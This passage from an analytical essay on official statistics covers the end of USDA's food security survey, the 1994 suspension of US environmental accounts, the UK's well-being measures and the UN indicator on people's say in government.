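Defenders of the new wording replied that the old label lacked construct validity, the degree to which an indicator measures the concept it is meant to measure. In the final survey, covering 2024, 69 percent of respondents in households with very low food security said they had been hungry but had not eaten because they could not afford enough food. Under the old label, USDA would have described the other 31 percent, about 2.2 million households, as having hunger, although their respondents had not reported it.

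This reply is convincing if hunger means pain or weakness. It is weaker if hunger means the inability to get enough food, which the 1984 task force called the word's ordinary sense, because the survey measured something close to that. The panel had a good reason to avoid using two names for one thing, but Beckmann was using the word as most of his audience would. The panel had also said that labels should fit the data and communicate a common understanding of what is being measured. "Very low food security" fits the data better than "hunger" but probably communicates less well. A reader who has never seen the questionnaire would probably not guess that in 32 percent of these households an adult had gone a whole day without eating because there was not enough money for food.

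The new labels also did not stop people from using the figures to talk about hunger. In *The End of the Food Security Supplement in the Current Population Survey*, a report for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Rachidi and Gundersen (2026) collect examples of politicians and charities claiming that one in five American children goes hungry. In 2024, 19.5 percent of children lived in food-insecure households, but only 5.9 percent had parents who reported any reduction in the children's own food, and 0.9 percent lived in households with very low food security among children. The claims also tend to describe a problem that occurred at some point in the year as a daily one.

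### The end of the series in 2025

On September 20, 2025, the department announced that it would end the reports, which it called "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous". In the press release, USDA (2025), it dismissed thirty years of results as "subjective, liberal fodder" and attributed the survey to the Clinton administration's wish to expand food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The press contact was the department's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP. The release gave no figure for the survey's cost.

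Its one statistical argument was that food insecurity had remained "virtually unchanged" although SNAP spending rose by more than 87 percent between 2019 and 2023. But the share of food-insecure households rose from 10.5 percent to 13.5 percent over those years, after dipping to 10.2 percent in 2021. Neither a flat nor a rising rate would show that SNAP had failed, because food prices and the end of pandemic aid also affected the rate. The 2006 panel had warned against judging food programmes by the national rate for this reason.

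The charge of politicization could refer to the survey's origins, results or users. Its origins were bipartisan, although the first survey took place under Clinton. Its results did not consistently favour one party. As CSIS notes, the survey found no rise in food insecurity in 2020 despite the pandemic, a result that reflected well on the first Trump administration. The survey also undermined some campaigners' claims. Several small studies had reported that more than half of college students were food insecure, and California and New Jersey created programmes against student hunger. Data from the national survey put the rate for full-time students aged 18 to 25 at between 9.1 and 9.9 percent from 2014 to 2018, well below the rate for other people their age.

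The charge is stronger against the people who used the statistics. Campaigners did exaggerate the figures, and Rachidi and Gundersen cite this as a flaw in how the measure works in public debate. But they also find USDA's own reports accurate and careful. The UN principles entitle agencies to correct the misuse of statistics, and the department could have done so more publicly without giving up the data.

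In December 2025 the department published the last report, which covered 2024. It found that 13.7 percent of households, or 18.3 million, had been food insecure at some time during the year, including 5.4 percent of all households, or 7.2 million, with very low food security. The overall rate was not statistically different from those of the previous two years but was the highest in about a decade.

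The new labels answered the objection that the survey did not measure what it was said to measure. Anti-hunger groups objected to the labels on political grounds but kept using the figures, and the series continued for nearly 19 years under presidents of both parties. It is unknown whether it would have lasted as long if its tables had still used the word "hunger". The objection in 2025 came from the other political side and concerned the survey's supposed purpose, which no choice of label could have changed. The department could end the survey without a vote in Congress, because the law had called for a plan and a recommended method but left the department to decide how long to use that method.

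### What remains, and the attempts at restoration

The government still collects some data on food hardship. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey includes food security questions, but its sample is too small for state estimates, and its published data leave out the answers to individual questions. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a federally funded survey that follows the same families over time, also includes these questions but omitted them between 2004 and 2014.

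The Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey produces faster results from a single question on whether the household had enough to eat in the last seven days. Statisticians call a household that sometimes or often did not have enough "food insufficient". The Food Research & Action Center, an advocacy group, reports in FRAC (2026) that about 18 million households, roughly 13 percent, were food insufficient in June 2025. In the USDA survey of December 2024, only 4.8 percent of households gave the equivalent answers to a similar question about the previous year. A shorter period ought to produce a lower figure, so the gap is probably due more to differences between the surveys than to a sudden rise in hardship. The pulse survey has a very low response rate, and many of its food-insufficient households said they could not get to a shop or felt unsafe going there. Its results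 therefore cannot be used to extend the older USDA series.

The interruption came at a bad time for evaluating food policy. A July 2025 law tightened SNAP's work requirements and moved some of its costs to the states. Douglas (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder* that a year later 4.7 million people, about 11 percent of participants, had lost their benefits. Matthew Rabbitt, who led the last three USDA reports, told Reuters that the United States was no longer monitoring food insecurity among children, because other surveys do not collect comparable information on them.

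Maine has started to replace the data with its own. The state had used the USDA figures to track progress towards its goal of ending hunger by 2030. In March 2026 its legislature passed a law requiring an annual state survey, the first of its kind in the country. The governor's office expects to produce a report by early 2027. But without a national survey, Maine cannot tell whether a change in its own rate is part of a wider trend.

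Two Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Food Assurance and Security Act* (2025) that November, and two Democratic senators followed with the U.S. Senate's *Food Assurance and Security Act* (2026) in June. Both bills would require the survey to use the old questions from 2026 to 2028. After that, officials could change them only with testing, public input and the approval of the Office of Management and Budget. These rules would protect the survey from another decision announced by press release, but they would somewhat weaken the principle that statisticians choose their own methods. Both bills also use the phrase "food insecurity and hunger", restoring the word "hunger", which USDA had removed.

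The sponsors, Blunt Rochester and Luján (2026), say in a summary titled *The Food Assurance and Security Act of 2026* that they want the survey back to see the effects of the SNAP cuts. That is a legitimate use of official statistics, but it will not persuade people who already regard the survey as a weapon against the administration. The survey was still closed at the end of November 2026, when Malveaux (2026) wrote about it in the newspaper column *Gratitude Is Not a Food Policy*. Even if Congress revives it, the series will have a gap for 2025.

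Bread for the World also wants the reports back, and in *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026) it quotes the category "very low food security" without objection. The 2006 blog post on the panel's report had warned that dropping "hunger" could lose the survey one of its main groups of supporters, but Bread for the World, at least, still supports the survey.

Rachidi and Gundersen propose restoring all 18 questions but narrowing the annual report's focus to very low food security, so that its main figure for 2024 would have been 5.4 percent instead of 13.7 percent. They argue that this severe category fits what people imagine when they hear about hunger, and that it lasts longer. Of the households that started in the severe category between 2001 and 2010, 40 percent had not left it a year later. Among those that started with low food security, 61 percent were food secure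 by then. The change would make exaggeration harder, but it would also remove most food-insecure households from the headline figure. A group that suspected a cover-up when only the words changed would then have more reason to suspect one.

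## Environmental accounts in the United States, stopped by Congress in 1994

The government ended the household food survey after thirty years, but the country's first official environmental accounts lasted less than one. In May 1994 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Commerce Department agency that calculates gross domestic product (GDP), introduced the "Integrated Economic and Environmental Satellite Accounts" (later documents often call them "Integrated Environmental and Economic") in its *Survey of Current Business* (1994). They included estimates of the nation's mineral wealth. Congress suspended the work within months, even though the accounts had a neutral title from the start.

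### Minerals as national wealth

GDP adds up the market value of what a country produces in a year. When a drilling rig wears out, national accountants subtract the loss, called depreciation, to arrive at net domestic product. They subtract nothing when a company empties an oil field, although the country has lost an asset, and they add nothing when a company finds a new field. The bureau proposed to treat minerals like machinery, counting discoveries as investment and subtracting extraction as depletion, the counterpart of depreciation.

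It did this in a satellite account, a set of tables kept beside the main accounts. A satellite account can use different definitions, so statisticians can experiment without changing GDP, which central banks and finance ministries rely on. The bureau planned three phases. It would start with oil, gas, coal and other minerals, go on to timber, fish and water, and finally estimate the value of clean air, lakes and national forests. It had completed only the mineral phase when Congress intervened.

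The work began in 1992, after economic advisers to President George H. W. Bush recommended it. On Earth Day in 1993, President Clinton gave high priority to what he called "Green GDP measures", a political name that was easier to remember than the statisticians' technical one. The bureau promised its first estimates within a year, and when they came out, the department issued a *Statement by Commerce Secretary Ronald H. Brown* (1994).

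The bureau wrote that economic accounts "do not provide normative data" and would not show the right price of a resource or the right amount to leave in the ground. Some observers expected the adjusted figures to prove that American growth was unsustainable, and the bureau warned them that these figures might differ little from the ordinary ones.

### How depletion changes a nation's income

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's companion article, *Accounting for Mineral Resources*, describes several ways to value a mineral reserve. One of the simplest works as follows for an imaginary country whose only mineral is oil.

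The country pumps 10 million barrels in a year and sells them at $20 each, for $200 million. Wages, materials and other running costs take $80 million, which leaves $120 million. Part of that is a return on the oil company's wells and equipment, which are worth $500 million. They lose $40 million of their value during the year, and their owners could have earned 6 percent, or $30 million, by investing elsewhere. Subtracting both leaves $50 million, or $5 a barrel, as the value of the oil itself, and this is the year's depletion.

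Suppose the company also finds 12 million barrels of new reserves, worth $60 million at $5 a barrel. The country's recorded income depends on which of these changes the accountants include.

| Millions of dollars | Ordinary accounts | With depletion only | With depletion and discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Depreciation | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Depletion | not counted | −50 | −50 |
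| Net domestic product | 900 | 850 | 910 |

The country looks poorer than in the ordinary accounts if only depletion is counted, but richer if discoveries are counted too. From 1942 to 1947, the Commerce Department deducted depletion without counting discoveries, but it stopped because the treatment was lopsided. Some economists still wanted to return to that method. They could point out that a big oil strike raises the price of land and shares but gives nobody anything to consume until someone sells the oil. The bureau replied that under this method, a country with growing reserves would appear to be running them down.

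The estimate also depends on what the owners could have earned elsewhere. At 10 percent instead of 6, the oil would be worth only $3 a barrel and the year's depletion would be $30 million. The method assumes that the value of a barrel in the ground rises at the rate of interest, so oil pumped in ten years is worth as much today as oil pumped now.

The real estimates varied just as widely. For 1987, the bureau estimated mineral depletion at $16.7 billion to $61.6 billion and additions to reserves at $16.6 billion to $64.6 billion. The two ranges are nearly the same, which suggests that the country was replacing roughly what it used. After adjustment for inflation, proved reserves were also worth about as much in 1991 as in 1958, and coal reserves had generally grown in value.

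In the ordinary accounts, mining companies earned an average annual return of 23.1 percent on their structures, equipment and inventories from 1958 to 1991. When the bureau also counted minerals among the industry's assets and adjusted its income for depletion and discoveries, the return fell to between 3.5 and 5.2 percent.

### What Congress objected to

The instruction to stop environmental accounting came in a House committee report on the Commerce Department's 1995 budget, not in a law. *Nature's Numbers* (National Research Council, 1999) reproduces the instruction. Such reports do not bind agencies as a statute does, but agencies rarely defy the committees that fund them. The committee accepted that the measurements might have value, but doubted that the department had dealt adequately with "appropriate methodology and proposed applications of the data", and expected the work to stop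 until an independent body had analysed both. It called the project "Green GDP" and then gave a version of the official name.

The doubts about methodology had some basis. Depending on the method, the country's mineral reserves in 1991 were worth $471 billion or $916 billion. One method gave some metal reserves a negative value. The bureau had no estimates of damage to air and water, so it filled those cells of its table by assuming that spending on pollution control exactly offset the harm. It labelled these figures as placeholders, but a legislator could reasonably have wondered what would replace them.

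The committee's second concern, about applications, was how people would use the figures. Alan Mollohan, a Democratic congressman from the coal-mining state of West Virginia, was more direct, predicting that somebody would say "that the coal industry isn't contributing anything to the country", as quoted in E Magazine's *Real Wealth*. The published figures did not support that claim, since they showed coal reserves growing. But an opponent of mining could have quoted the fall in the industry's rate of return, and the third phase would have put a price on dirty air, which was a greater threat to coal.

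Joel Darmstadter, of the research institute Resources for the Future, wrote after the review that the reasons the work became unwelcome in Congress had "never been made entirely clear". Mollohan's fear is the clearest evidence of a motive. E Magazine, an environmental publication, treats it as the explanation, but one congressman's remark does not show why a whole committee acted. Party rivalry explains little, because Democrats controlled both houses in 1994 and the president who had promoted the accounts was also a Democrat.

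Some supporters of environmental accounting expected it to discredit the usual picture of growth. The Atlantic Monthly's *If the GDP Is Up, Why Is America Down?* (1995), by members of a group campaigning for new measures of progress, argued that GDP records the depletion of oil wells and cod stocks as a gain. It quoted the economist Herman Daly's complaint that national accounting treats the earth as a business in liquidation. The article appeared a year after the suspension, but the bureau had already noticed similar expectations in 1994.

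Mollohan and the campaigners thus expected the accounts to be used in much the same way, and the first results gave little support to either side. This is the main reason to doubt that a neutral title could have saved the programme. The case is an imperfect test, however, because the president had already given the accounts a livelier name and publicly backed them. A duller announcement might have attracted less attention.

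Official figures on the cost of pollution control ended at about the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997) reports that the Census Bureau's annual survey of manufacturers' costs and the Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimates of total spending both stopped after the 1994 data. That year the nation spent $122 billion on pollution control, or 1.76 percent of GDP. Companies that wanted lighter regulation could use these figures as easily as environmentalists could, so hostility to green statistics does not obviously explain why they ended.

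### The 1999 review

The Commerce Department asked the National Academy of Sciences for the independent analysis. A panel led by the Yale economist William Nordhaus examined the accounts' objectivity, methodology and applications. Nordhaus was already involved in the argument. In the early 1970s he and James Tobin had published a well-known attempt to adjust national income for leisure, pollution and other things that markets leave out.

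The National Research Council panel backed the bureau on nearly every point. It called the mineral accounts a serious and professional effort that relied on "sound and objective measures", and recommended that Congress authorize and fund the bureau to resume the work. It thought the United States had fallen behind other countries since 1994. It also found the results useful because they established for the first time that mineral wealth was a small part of the nation's total wealth and had stayed roughly constant.

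The panel identified technical problems. The estimates left out reserves that companies had not yet proved, and short-run price swings could distort the value of the rest. For things without a market price, the panel wanted the bureau to rely on people's behaviour wherever possible. A statistician can estimate the value of a lake, for example, from what visitors spend to reach it. Asking people what they would pay to keep the lake clean is more controversial, because they don't have to hand over the money. Nordhaus concluded in *The Future of Environmental and Augmented National Accounts* that a full set of accounts would still need such surveys. The most contested part of the bureau's plan was potentially also the most important, because the panel expected air quality to be the most significant sector in environmental accounts.

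The panel wanted broader accounts than the bureau did, preferring a comprehensive set that would also cover unpaid work, education and the use of people's time. It estimated that a small programme would cost about $1.5 million a year and a full one about $10 million a year for a decade or more. It insisted that the money should not come from the main national accounts, which should continue to cover mostly market activity.

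At a 2008 hearing in the U.S. Senate, *Rethinking the Gross Domestic Product as a Measurement of National Strength*, the bureau's director, Steven Landefeld, explained that including uncertain and subjective values in GDP could make it less useful for managing the economy. Keeping environmental accounts separate from GDP addresses this concern. The same arrangement would also suit the AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues propose. A statistical agency could estimate the income from AI systems in a satellite account without changing the definitions of labour and capital. But Congress suspended the environmental satellite account in 1994, so this arrangement protects GDP better than it protects the new series.

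The review met the House committee's condition, but the work did not resume. A Commerce Department spokesman told E Magazine that the bureau had received no money for the second phase and had no plans to continue. The bureau's history, *Statistical Strides in a Fast-Paced World*, lists the accounts as "later discontinued". If methodology had been the only obstacle, the panel's approval should have removed it. But a lack of money or interest may have kept the programme closed, even if nobody in Congress still opposed it.

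### Whether an international standard would have helped

Congress suspended the accounts even though the bureau had modelled them on a United Nations handbook and explained this in its first article. In 1989 international experts had concluded that they could not agree in time to build the environment into the System of National Accounts, the guidelines that most countries follow in calculating GDP. They settled on a satellite account instead, and the United Nations prepared the handbook for it.

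In 2012 the UN Statistical Commission adopted the central framework of the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting as a standard, which gave it more authority than the earlier handbook. *Measuring and Accounting for Environmental Public Goods*, by Muller, Fenichel and Bohman, traces how other countries took up environmental accounting. A 2011 European Union regulation required member states to compile some environmental accounts, including air emissions accounts, and report them to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Britain started natural capital accounts in 2014 and included them as experimental statistics in the 2020 edition of its main national accounts publication.

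Many of these accounts measure physical things, which lets statisticians avoid the hardest arguments. British statisticians, for example, report that England's woodland grew from about 1.13 million hectares in 1990 to 1.31 million in 2021, mostly through the conversion of farmland. A landowner and a conservationist can accept those figures without agreeing on what a wood is worth. The UN made a similar distinction in 2021, when it adopted the physical part of its guidance on ecosystems as a standard but left the part on monetary value experimental.

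A standard helps an agency defend its definitions, but it does not provide funding or stop a government from cancelling the series. China published a green GDP for 2004 but withheld the next edition after provincial governments objected, even though international guidance on environmental accounting already existed. In the United States, the 2012 standard did not by itself revive the accounts, and neither did several favourable reports, including one in 2007 from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

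The EU regulation offers stronger protection because it makes the accounts a legal duty. A member state's finance minister who disliked the results could not simply end the reports. The comparison is limited because the countries that passed such laws were probably those where fewer powerful people objected to the accounts. Still, the comparison suggests that agencies should want a legal mandate for a series on human influence, as well as an agreed definition.

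### The 2023 strategy and its uncertain status

In January 2023 the Biden administration published a plan to try again, the *National Strategy to Develop Statistics for Environmental-Economic Decisions*. Equitable Growth, a Washington research organization that supported the plan, summarized it in *Maybe some Earth Day soon, we'll know what nature is worth*. Agencies would follow the UN standard and publish one headline figure each year, the change in the value of the country's natural assets. The administration asked Congress for $8 million for the Bureau of Economic Analysis to begin the work.

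The new title was as neutral as the old one, and this time the bureau could point to an agreed international standard. But the strategy recommended publishing the headline figure in April, to coincide with Earth Day and attract more coverage. This might well have worked, but it would also have tied an official statistic to a campaigning event and given a sceptical committee an easy reason to think the purpose was advocacy. The figure also implied a judgement, since readers were supposed to take a positive number as a sign of good stewardship. Some environmentalists object to such figures because they think any price on nature will be too low.

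The strategy was an executive branch plan rather than a law, so the Trump administration could abandon it in 2025 without a vote in Congress, as it did with the food security report. It is unclear whether the administration has formally withdrawn the plan or how much of the work continued into 2026.

In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a revised System of National Accounts that treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production in the main accounts. If the bureau follows it, ordinary net domestic product will subtract depletion, which the 1994 accounts kept separate from the main figures.

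## National well-being, adopted under its own name

A neutral title did not protect the American environmental accounts. British statisticians kept the name "well-being", which implies approval, and have published figures under it since 2011.

On November 25, 2010, Prime Minister David Cameron asked Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) to devise a new way of measuring well-being. Britain was recovering from a deep recession, and in *PM speech on wellbeing*, Cameron (2010) answered three objections: that the idea distracted from the economy, that governments can do little to make people feel better, and that nobody can measure well-being properly. He promised to keep measuring GDP and said he would roll his eyes at anyone who tried to reduce human happiness to one statistic.

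Journalists called the national well-being project "Mr. Cameron's Happiness Index". Paul Allin, who directed it at the ONS, objects to every part of that phrase in *New Statistics for Old?* He writes that the ONS started the work itself. It had announced its interest in 2007 and bid for funds in June 2010, five months before Cameron's speech. The measures covered much more than happiness, and they did not form an index. But the National Statistician, Jil Matheson, wrote in the ONS's *Measuring National Well-being* (2011) that she had accepted an invitation from the prime minister. Cameron probably gave a grand launch to a plan the ONS already had.

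Much of the plan came from a commission that French President Nicolas Sarkozy had set up under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. In 2009 the commission advised statistical offices to ask people in surveys how they judged their own lives.

### Consulting the public

The ONS began with a national debate rather than a precise definition. From November 2010 to April 2011 it asked people "What matters to you?" About 2,750 people took part in 175 events, and 34,000 responses arrived online and by other routes, according to ONS figures quoted in Susan Oman's *‘Free-text’ and ‘forced-choices’*. BBC News reported in *UK considers factors for a national well-being index* that common themes included health, friends and family, job satisfaction, economic security, the environment and education.

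The statisticians turned these answers into domains, or broad areas of life, and proposed measures for each. They put individual well-being at the centre, surrounded by six areas that affect it directly, such as health, and three that form its setting: governance, the economy and the natural environment. In a second consultation, which ended in January 2012, they asked whether the list was complete, each domain had the right scope, and the balance between subjective and objective measures was right. The 1,800 responses broadly supported the proposals. The resulting framework had 10 domains and 38 measures, according to the government's page *National wellbeing*.

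### Four questions and no total score

In April 2011 the ONS added four questions to its Annual Population Survey, which interviewed about 165,000 adults a year. People answer each on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"):

- how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays
- how far they feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile
- how happy they felt yesterday
- how anxious they felt yesterday

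The questions reflect different views of what well-being is. The first asks for a judgement of life as a whole. The second asks about meaning and purpose, following the eudaimonic tradition that goes back to Aristotle. The last two ask about emotions. By including all four, the ONS avoided choosing one view.

It chose to ask a large sample a few questions rather than spend the same money asking a small sample many questions. The large sample let it publish results for 405 local areas, and the short set of questions was easier for other government surveys to copy.

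The ONS publishes the four results separately. A nurse after a hard week might answer 9 for worthwhile, 4 for happy and 8 for anxious. To combine these into one score, someone would have to decide how much anxiety a sense of purpose is worth. Combining the 10 domains would require similar judgments, which the ONS also leaves to users. It also avoids tying its figures closely to particular policies. The Treasury has included well-being data in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, so officials who use the data that way have to defend the value they place on a change in well-being.

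The ONS does make some evaluations itself instead of leaving them all to users. *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (June 2026) describes a long-term "positive trajectory" in personal well-being. In calling the trajectory positive, the ONS assumes that higher satisfaction is better, which hardly anyone disputes. For other measures, it is less obvious which direction is better, and Allin reports that in 2012 the ONS was still asking whether a rise always meant progress. This difficulty would arise more often in a series on human influence.

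### Making value judgements in the open

Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* defends mixed claims such as "long commutes lower well-being" and uses the British consultation as an example. She warns of imposition, when researchers adopt a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, and of inattention, when researchers fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. Her example of inattention is a Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply what "evaluation" means.

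Stating the value judgements openly keeps them from going unnoticed, but they can still be imposed on people who do not share them. Where people disagree about the values, researchers should check whether a finding holds under every serious definition of well-being. If it does, nobody has to choose between the definitions, but some findings depend on the definition used. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth raises well-being depends on which of the two a government measures.

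For such cases Alexandrova suggests "deliberative polls", in which participants discuss the options and try to agree. The participants would be scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a representative sample of the people it will affect.

Alexandrova argues that philosophers or elected politicians can't settle the values in advance and leave statisticians only to count, because value judgements keep coming up during the research. Someone who defines well-being as authentic happiness, for instance, still has to decide what makes happiness authentic. Researchers also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists think attachment is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what institutions do to orphans.

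She concludes that the ONS measure "arguably" passed her test. But the ONS relied on public events and an open questionnaire, so its consultation was less demanding than the one she proposes.

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, want the public involved earlier. They describe three ways to handle a value-laden concept: turn it into a technical term, let the researchers make the value judgement, or settle that judgement through a legitimate political process. They favour the third when the research is close to policy, and recommend coproduction, in which the people affected help to design the measure.

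Researchers tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether its clients were thriving. After 1,550 of its users answered a survey, a working group of academics, charity staff and people who had experienced financial hardship interviewed one another and drafted an account of thriving. Another 12 people who had experienced hardship then suggested changes, mostly to the wording. The project paid participants from outside the university the London living wage.

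By the time of the article, the group had produced a definition and some possible questions but no validated scale. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that the method may not suit national statistics, which have to serve a much larger and more varied population. An agency could still use it for a narrower subject, such as how much say warehouse workers have when software sets their shifts. The workers, their managers and statisticians could write the questions together.

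### Whether the consultation settled the question

The most direct criticism of the British debate concerns who took part. *Is there more to well-being than economics* (2011), on Queen Mary University of London's History of Emotions Blog, called it a "rather haphazard method of canvassing public opinion". The 34,000 responses came from volunteers in a country of about 63 million people. The ONS relied on these responses when deciding what to ask about, although it would never estimate unemployment that way and used a large, carefully drawn sample to find out how people felt.

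In its defence, the debate was meant to collect concerns, not to estimate how many people held each one. Common concerns such as health can be found without a random sample. The ONS also gave the public later chances to object, including a *Review of the Measures of National Well-being* (2022). This defence is weaker for people who never respond to consultations, because nobody knows what they would have added. A representative panel of the kind Alexandrova proposes would answer most of the objection but would cost more.

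Even a perfect consultation would leave value judgments in the result. At Cameron's launch, a questioner noted that the prime minister approved of marriage while the leader of the opposition had not married, and asked how a national measure would handle that. An agency that counted marriages as a gain would be taking Cameron's side. If it instead asked people how satisfied they were with their relationships, it would leave the choice to each couple but assume that satisfaction is what counts. Alexandrova accepts that every definition rules out some findings. A life satisfaction survey, for example, cannot show that someone who constantly complains is doing well. Her procedure makes such assumptions visible and gives people a chance to reject them. Publishing many measures also helps, because a reader who rejects one can use another.

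In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) doubts, on technical grounds, that researchers can build sound numerical scales if the scales must also fit the values of each group studied. Early scales of earthquake intensity ranked earthquakes partly by effects that mattered to people, such as "general panic", and nobody could show that a step between two low levels was as large as a step between two high ones. Seismologists later measured the size of earthquakes precisely, but only by excluding such concerns from their scales. Ohnesorge notes that well-being scales have not passed the necessary tests.

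A change in the national average is hard to interpret if the step from 4 to 5 on the life satisfaction scale is not equal to the step from 8 to 9. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing the share of people who give each answer. The objection is weaker against the British consultation, because the public debated the domains of well-being, while the four questions and their scale came from academic research.

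### A government that asks for its own measure

Cameron had political reasons to welcome the statistics. He spoke of his government's "instincts" that people are more fulfilled when they control their own lives and belong to something larger, and he linked these to school choice and to the "Big Society", his programme for community action. Survey results that supported this view would have made those policies look scientific. When someone asked about religion, he suggested that faith groups give people more control over their lives, then admitted that he was looking for evidence to support an opinion he already held. He asked Matheson whether he would find any. She answered that the ONS would independently collect and publish whatever evidence there was.

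The later record mostly supports her. The ONS kept its four questions largely unchanged, and the programme has outlasted Cameron and produced results that governments would not have chosen. Carnegie UK's *Life in UK not improving for average person, official statistics show* (2026) reports that official figures in February 2026 showed that trust in government had fallen since the general election and that life satisfaction was still below its pre-pandemic level. In June the ONS reported a more positive trend, but the comparison was with five years earlier, when the pandemic was still under way. A minister and an opponent could each quote the result that suited them. The ONS generally uses the same five-year interval, which makes it harder to accuse the agency of picking a flattering starting point.

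Political neglect has been a bigger problem for the well-being statistics than political favour. Allin found that the Treasury's annual report for 2012–13 mentioned well-being only in connection with its own staff. When he wrote, no law required the statistics, and the ONS gives priority to those required by law.

The figures come from the Annual Population Survey, whose statistics lost their accredited status in October 2024. The regulator gives that status to statistics it has found to meet the official code. The ONS temporarily paused its detailed well-being release but planned to keep publishing national and regional estimates, as Fitzner explained in *Grant Fitzner to Ed Humpherson*, a letter to the regulator. In February 2026 the ONS cut its main well-being dashboard from four editions a year to one, with a shorter quarterly set of measures. It also stopped developing its "Beyond GDP"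 statistics, as Research Live reported in *ONS outlines details of health, wellbeing and climate statistics cuts*.

In its *Update on the future of the survey* (2026), the ONS described these decisions as part of a plan to put quality over quantity. It cut the population survey's resources to strengthen another survey used for GDP and prices. It did not cite any objection to the concept of well-being as a reason. The four questions remain, and the ONS's *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, August 2026* (2026) reports results for all of them.

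### Well-being at the United Nations

International work was expanding while the ONS was cutting back. In 2025 the UN Statistical Commission set up an Expert Group on Well-being Measurement to do the technical groundwork for a political debate on alternatives to GDP, according to the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported that by early 2026 the group had 23 members from 16 countries and 37 from international and regional organisations.

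A separate body has led the political side. At member states' request, the Secretary-General appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025 to recommend a limited set of indicators that any country could use. The group published its final report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), the following May. According to the United Nations, it proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, many of them taken from the Sustainable Development Goals. The group's *Interim Progress Report* (2025) had acknowledged national well-being frameworks as an inspiration.

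In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the technical group's plan for a Framework for Inclusive and Sustainable Well-being. The plan includes sending draft chapters out for worldwide consultation and completing the framework in two phases, so that it can reflect the High-Level Group's conclusions. The Commission asked for indicators that are transparent, practical, comparable and relevant to policy. It also asked for domains that reflect the concerns of different regions and for more countries to take part. Allin had warned years earlier that a standard that makes countries comparable may leave out what matters most in one of them.

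Governments with very different politics have therefore agreed to work on well-being under its own name. But the Commission has endorsed a programme of work, not a finished standard, and its endorsement doesn't require any country to collect data. Member states have held informal consultations on the High-Level Group's report since May, and the Commission has asked its bureau to consider how to bring the subject to its February 2027 session.

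The statisticians intend to fully align their framework with the High-Level Group's work. This could give the choice of domains some of the political legitimacy that Alexandrova and Fabian want, but states are not the people whose well-being is at issue, and they may prefer to leave out subjects that embarrass them. The areas that the technical group considers indispensable are subjective well-being, physical health, education and skills, housing and security, work, and the natural and digital environment. Unlike the British framework, this list does not include governance, so a country could do well in every listed area while its citizens lost their say in how they were governed.

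## People's say in government as an official statistic

At least one form of human influence, people's say in government, already has an official international indicator. The UN's well-being experts left governance off their list of indispensable areas, but it is covered by the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of aims for 2030 that member states adopted in 2015. Under Goal 16, on peace, justice and institutions, they promised responsive, inclusive, participatory and representative decision-making. The UN tracks that promise partly through indicator 16.7.2, the proportion of people who believe that decision-making is inclusive and responsive.

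### Two questions and one percentage

According to the United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2023), interviewers should ask adults two questions. The first is how far their country's political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does", which covers inclusiveness, or whether people can voice their views. The second is how far it allows people like them to have an influence on politics, which covers responsiveness, or whether politicians and institutions listen and act.

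People choose from five answers. The statistical office counts the top three as positive, leaves out anyone who refused to answer or did not know, and averages the results for the two questions. The UN gives this example:

| Answer | Having a say | Having an influence |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 16% |
| Very little | 22% | 30% |
| Some | 26% | 26% |
| A lot | 34% | 14% |
| A great deal | 10% | 14% |
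| Positive answers | 70% | 54% |

In this example, the indicator is the average of 70 and 54, or 62 percent. The share of people who gave positive answers to both questions could be anywhere from 24 percent, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 54 percent, if everyone who feels they have an influence also feels they have a say. The 62 percent is therefore not the share who believe decision-making is both inclusive and responsive.

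The result also depends heavily on counting "some" as positive. If only "a lot" and "a great deal" counted, the indicator would be 36 percent. And if everyone who answered "a great deal" this year answered "some" in the next survey, the indicator would still be 62 percent even though those people felt much less influential, so it could miss a gradual loss of influence. The UN asks countries to report the share of people who gave each answer, so readers can check for this.

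The UN expects national statistical offices to collect the data in official household surveys at least once every two years. Offices can add the two questions to an existing survey, but they must not ask only heads of household. Each person has to report how much say they feel they have, whereas one adult could describe the whole household's meals in the American food survey. Offices should also aim to run the survey in the middle of an electoral term, because people answer more positively at the start of a term than at the end.

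People wary of criticizing the government may give official interviewers flattering answers. The UN's tests found no systematic sign of this, but the UN still advises statistical offices to compare their results with those of independent surveys and to treat a large number of refusals as a possible warning.

One such survey is the European Social Survey, which has asked both questions since 2016. In 2023 official figures still could not be compared worldwide, because the countries that measured the subject used different questions and answer scales. The UN therefore suggested using unofficial surveys for the official indicator in the meantime, provided that national offices validated the data.

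### Believing one has a say and having one

Political scientists call the belief that politicians will listen and act "external political efficacy". They distinguish it from internal efficacy, people's confidence in their own ability to understand politics and take part. Political efficacy has been studied since the 1950s, and the UN indicator covers only the external kind.

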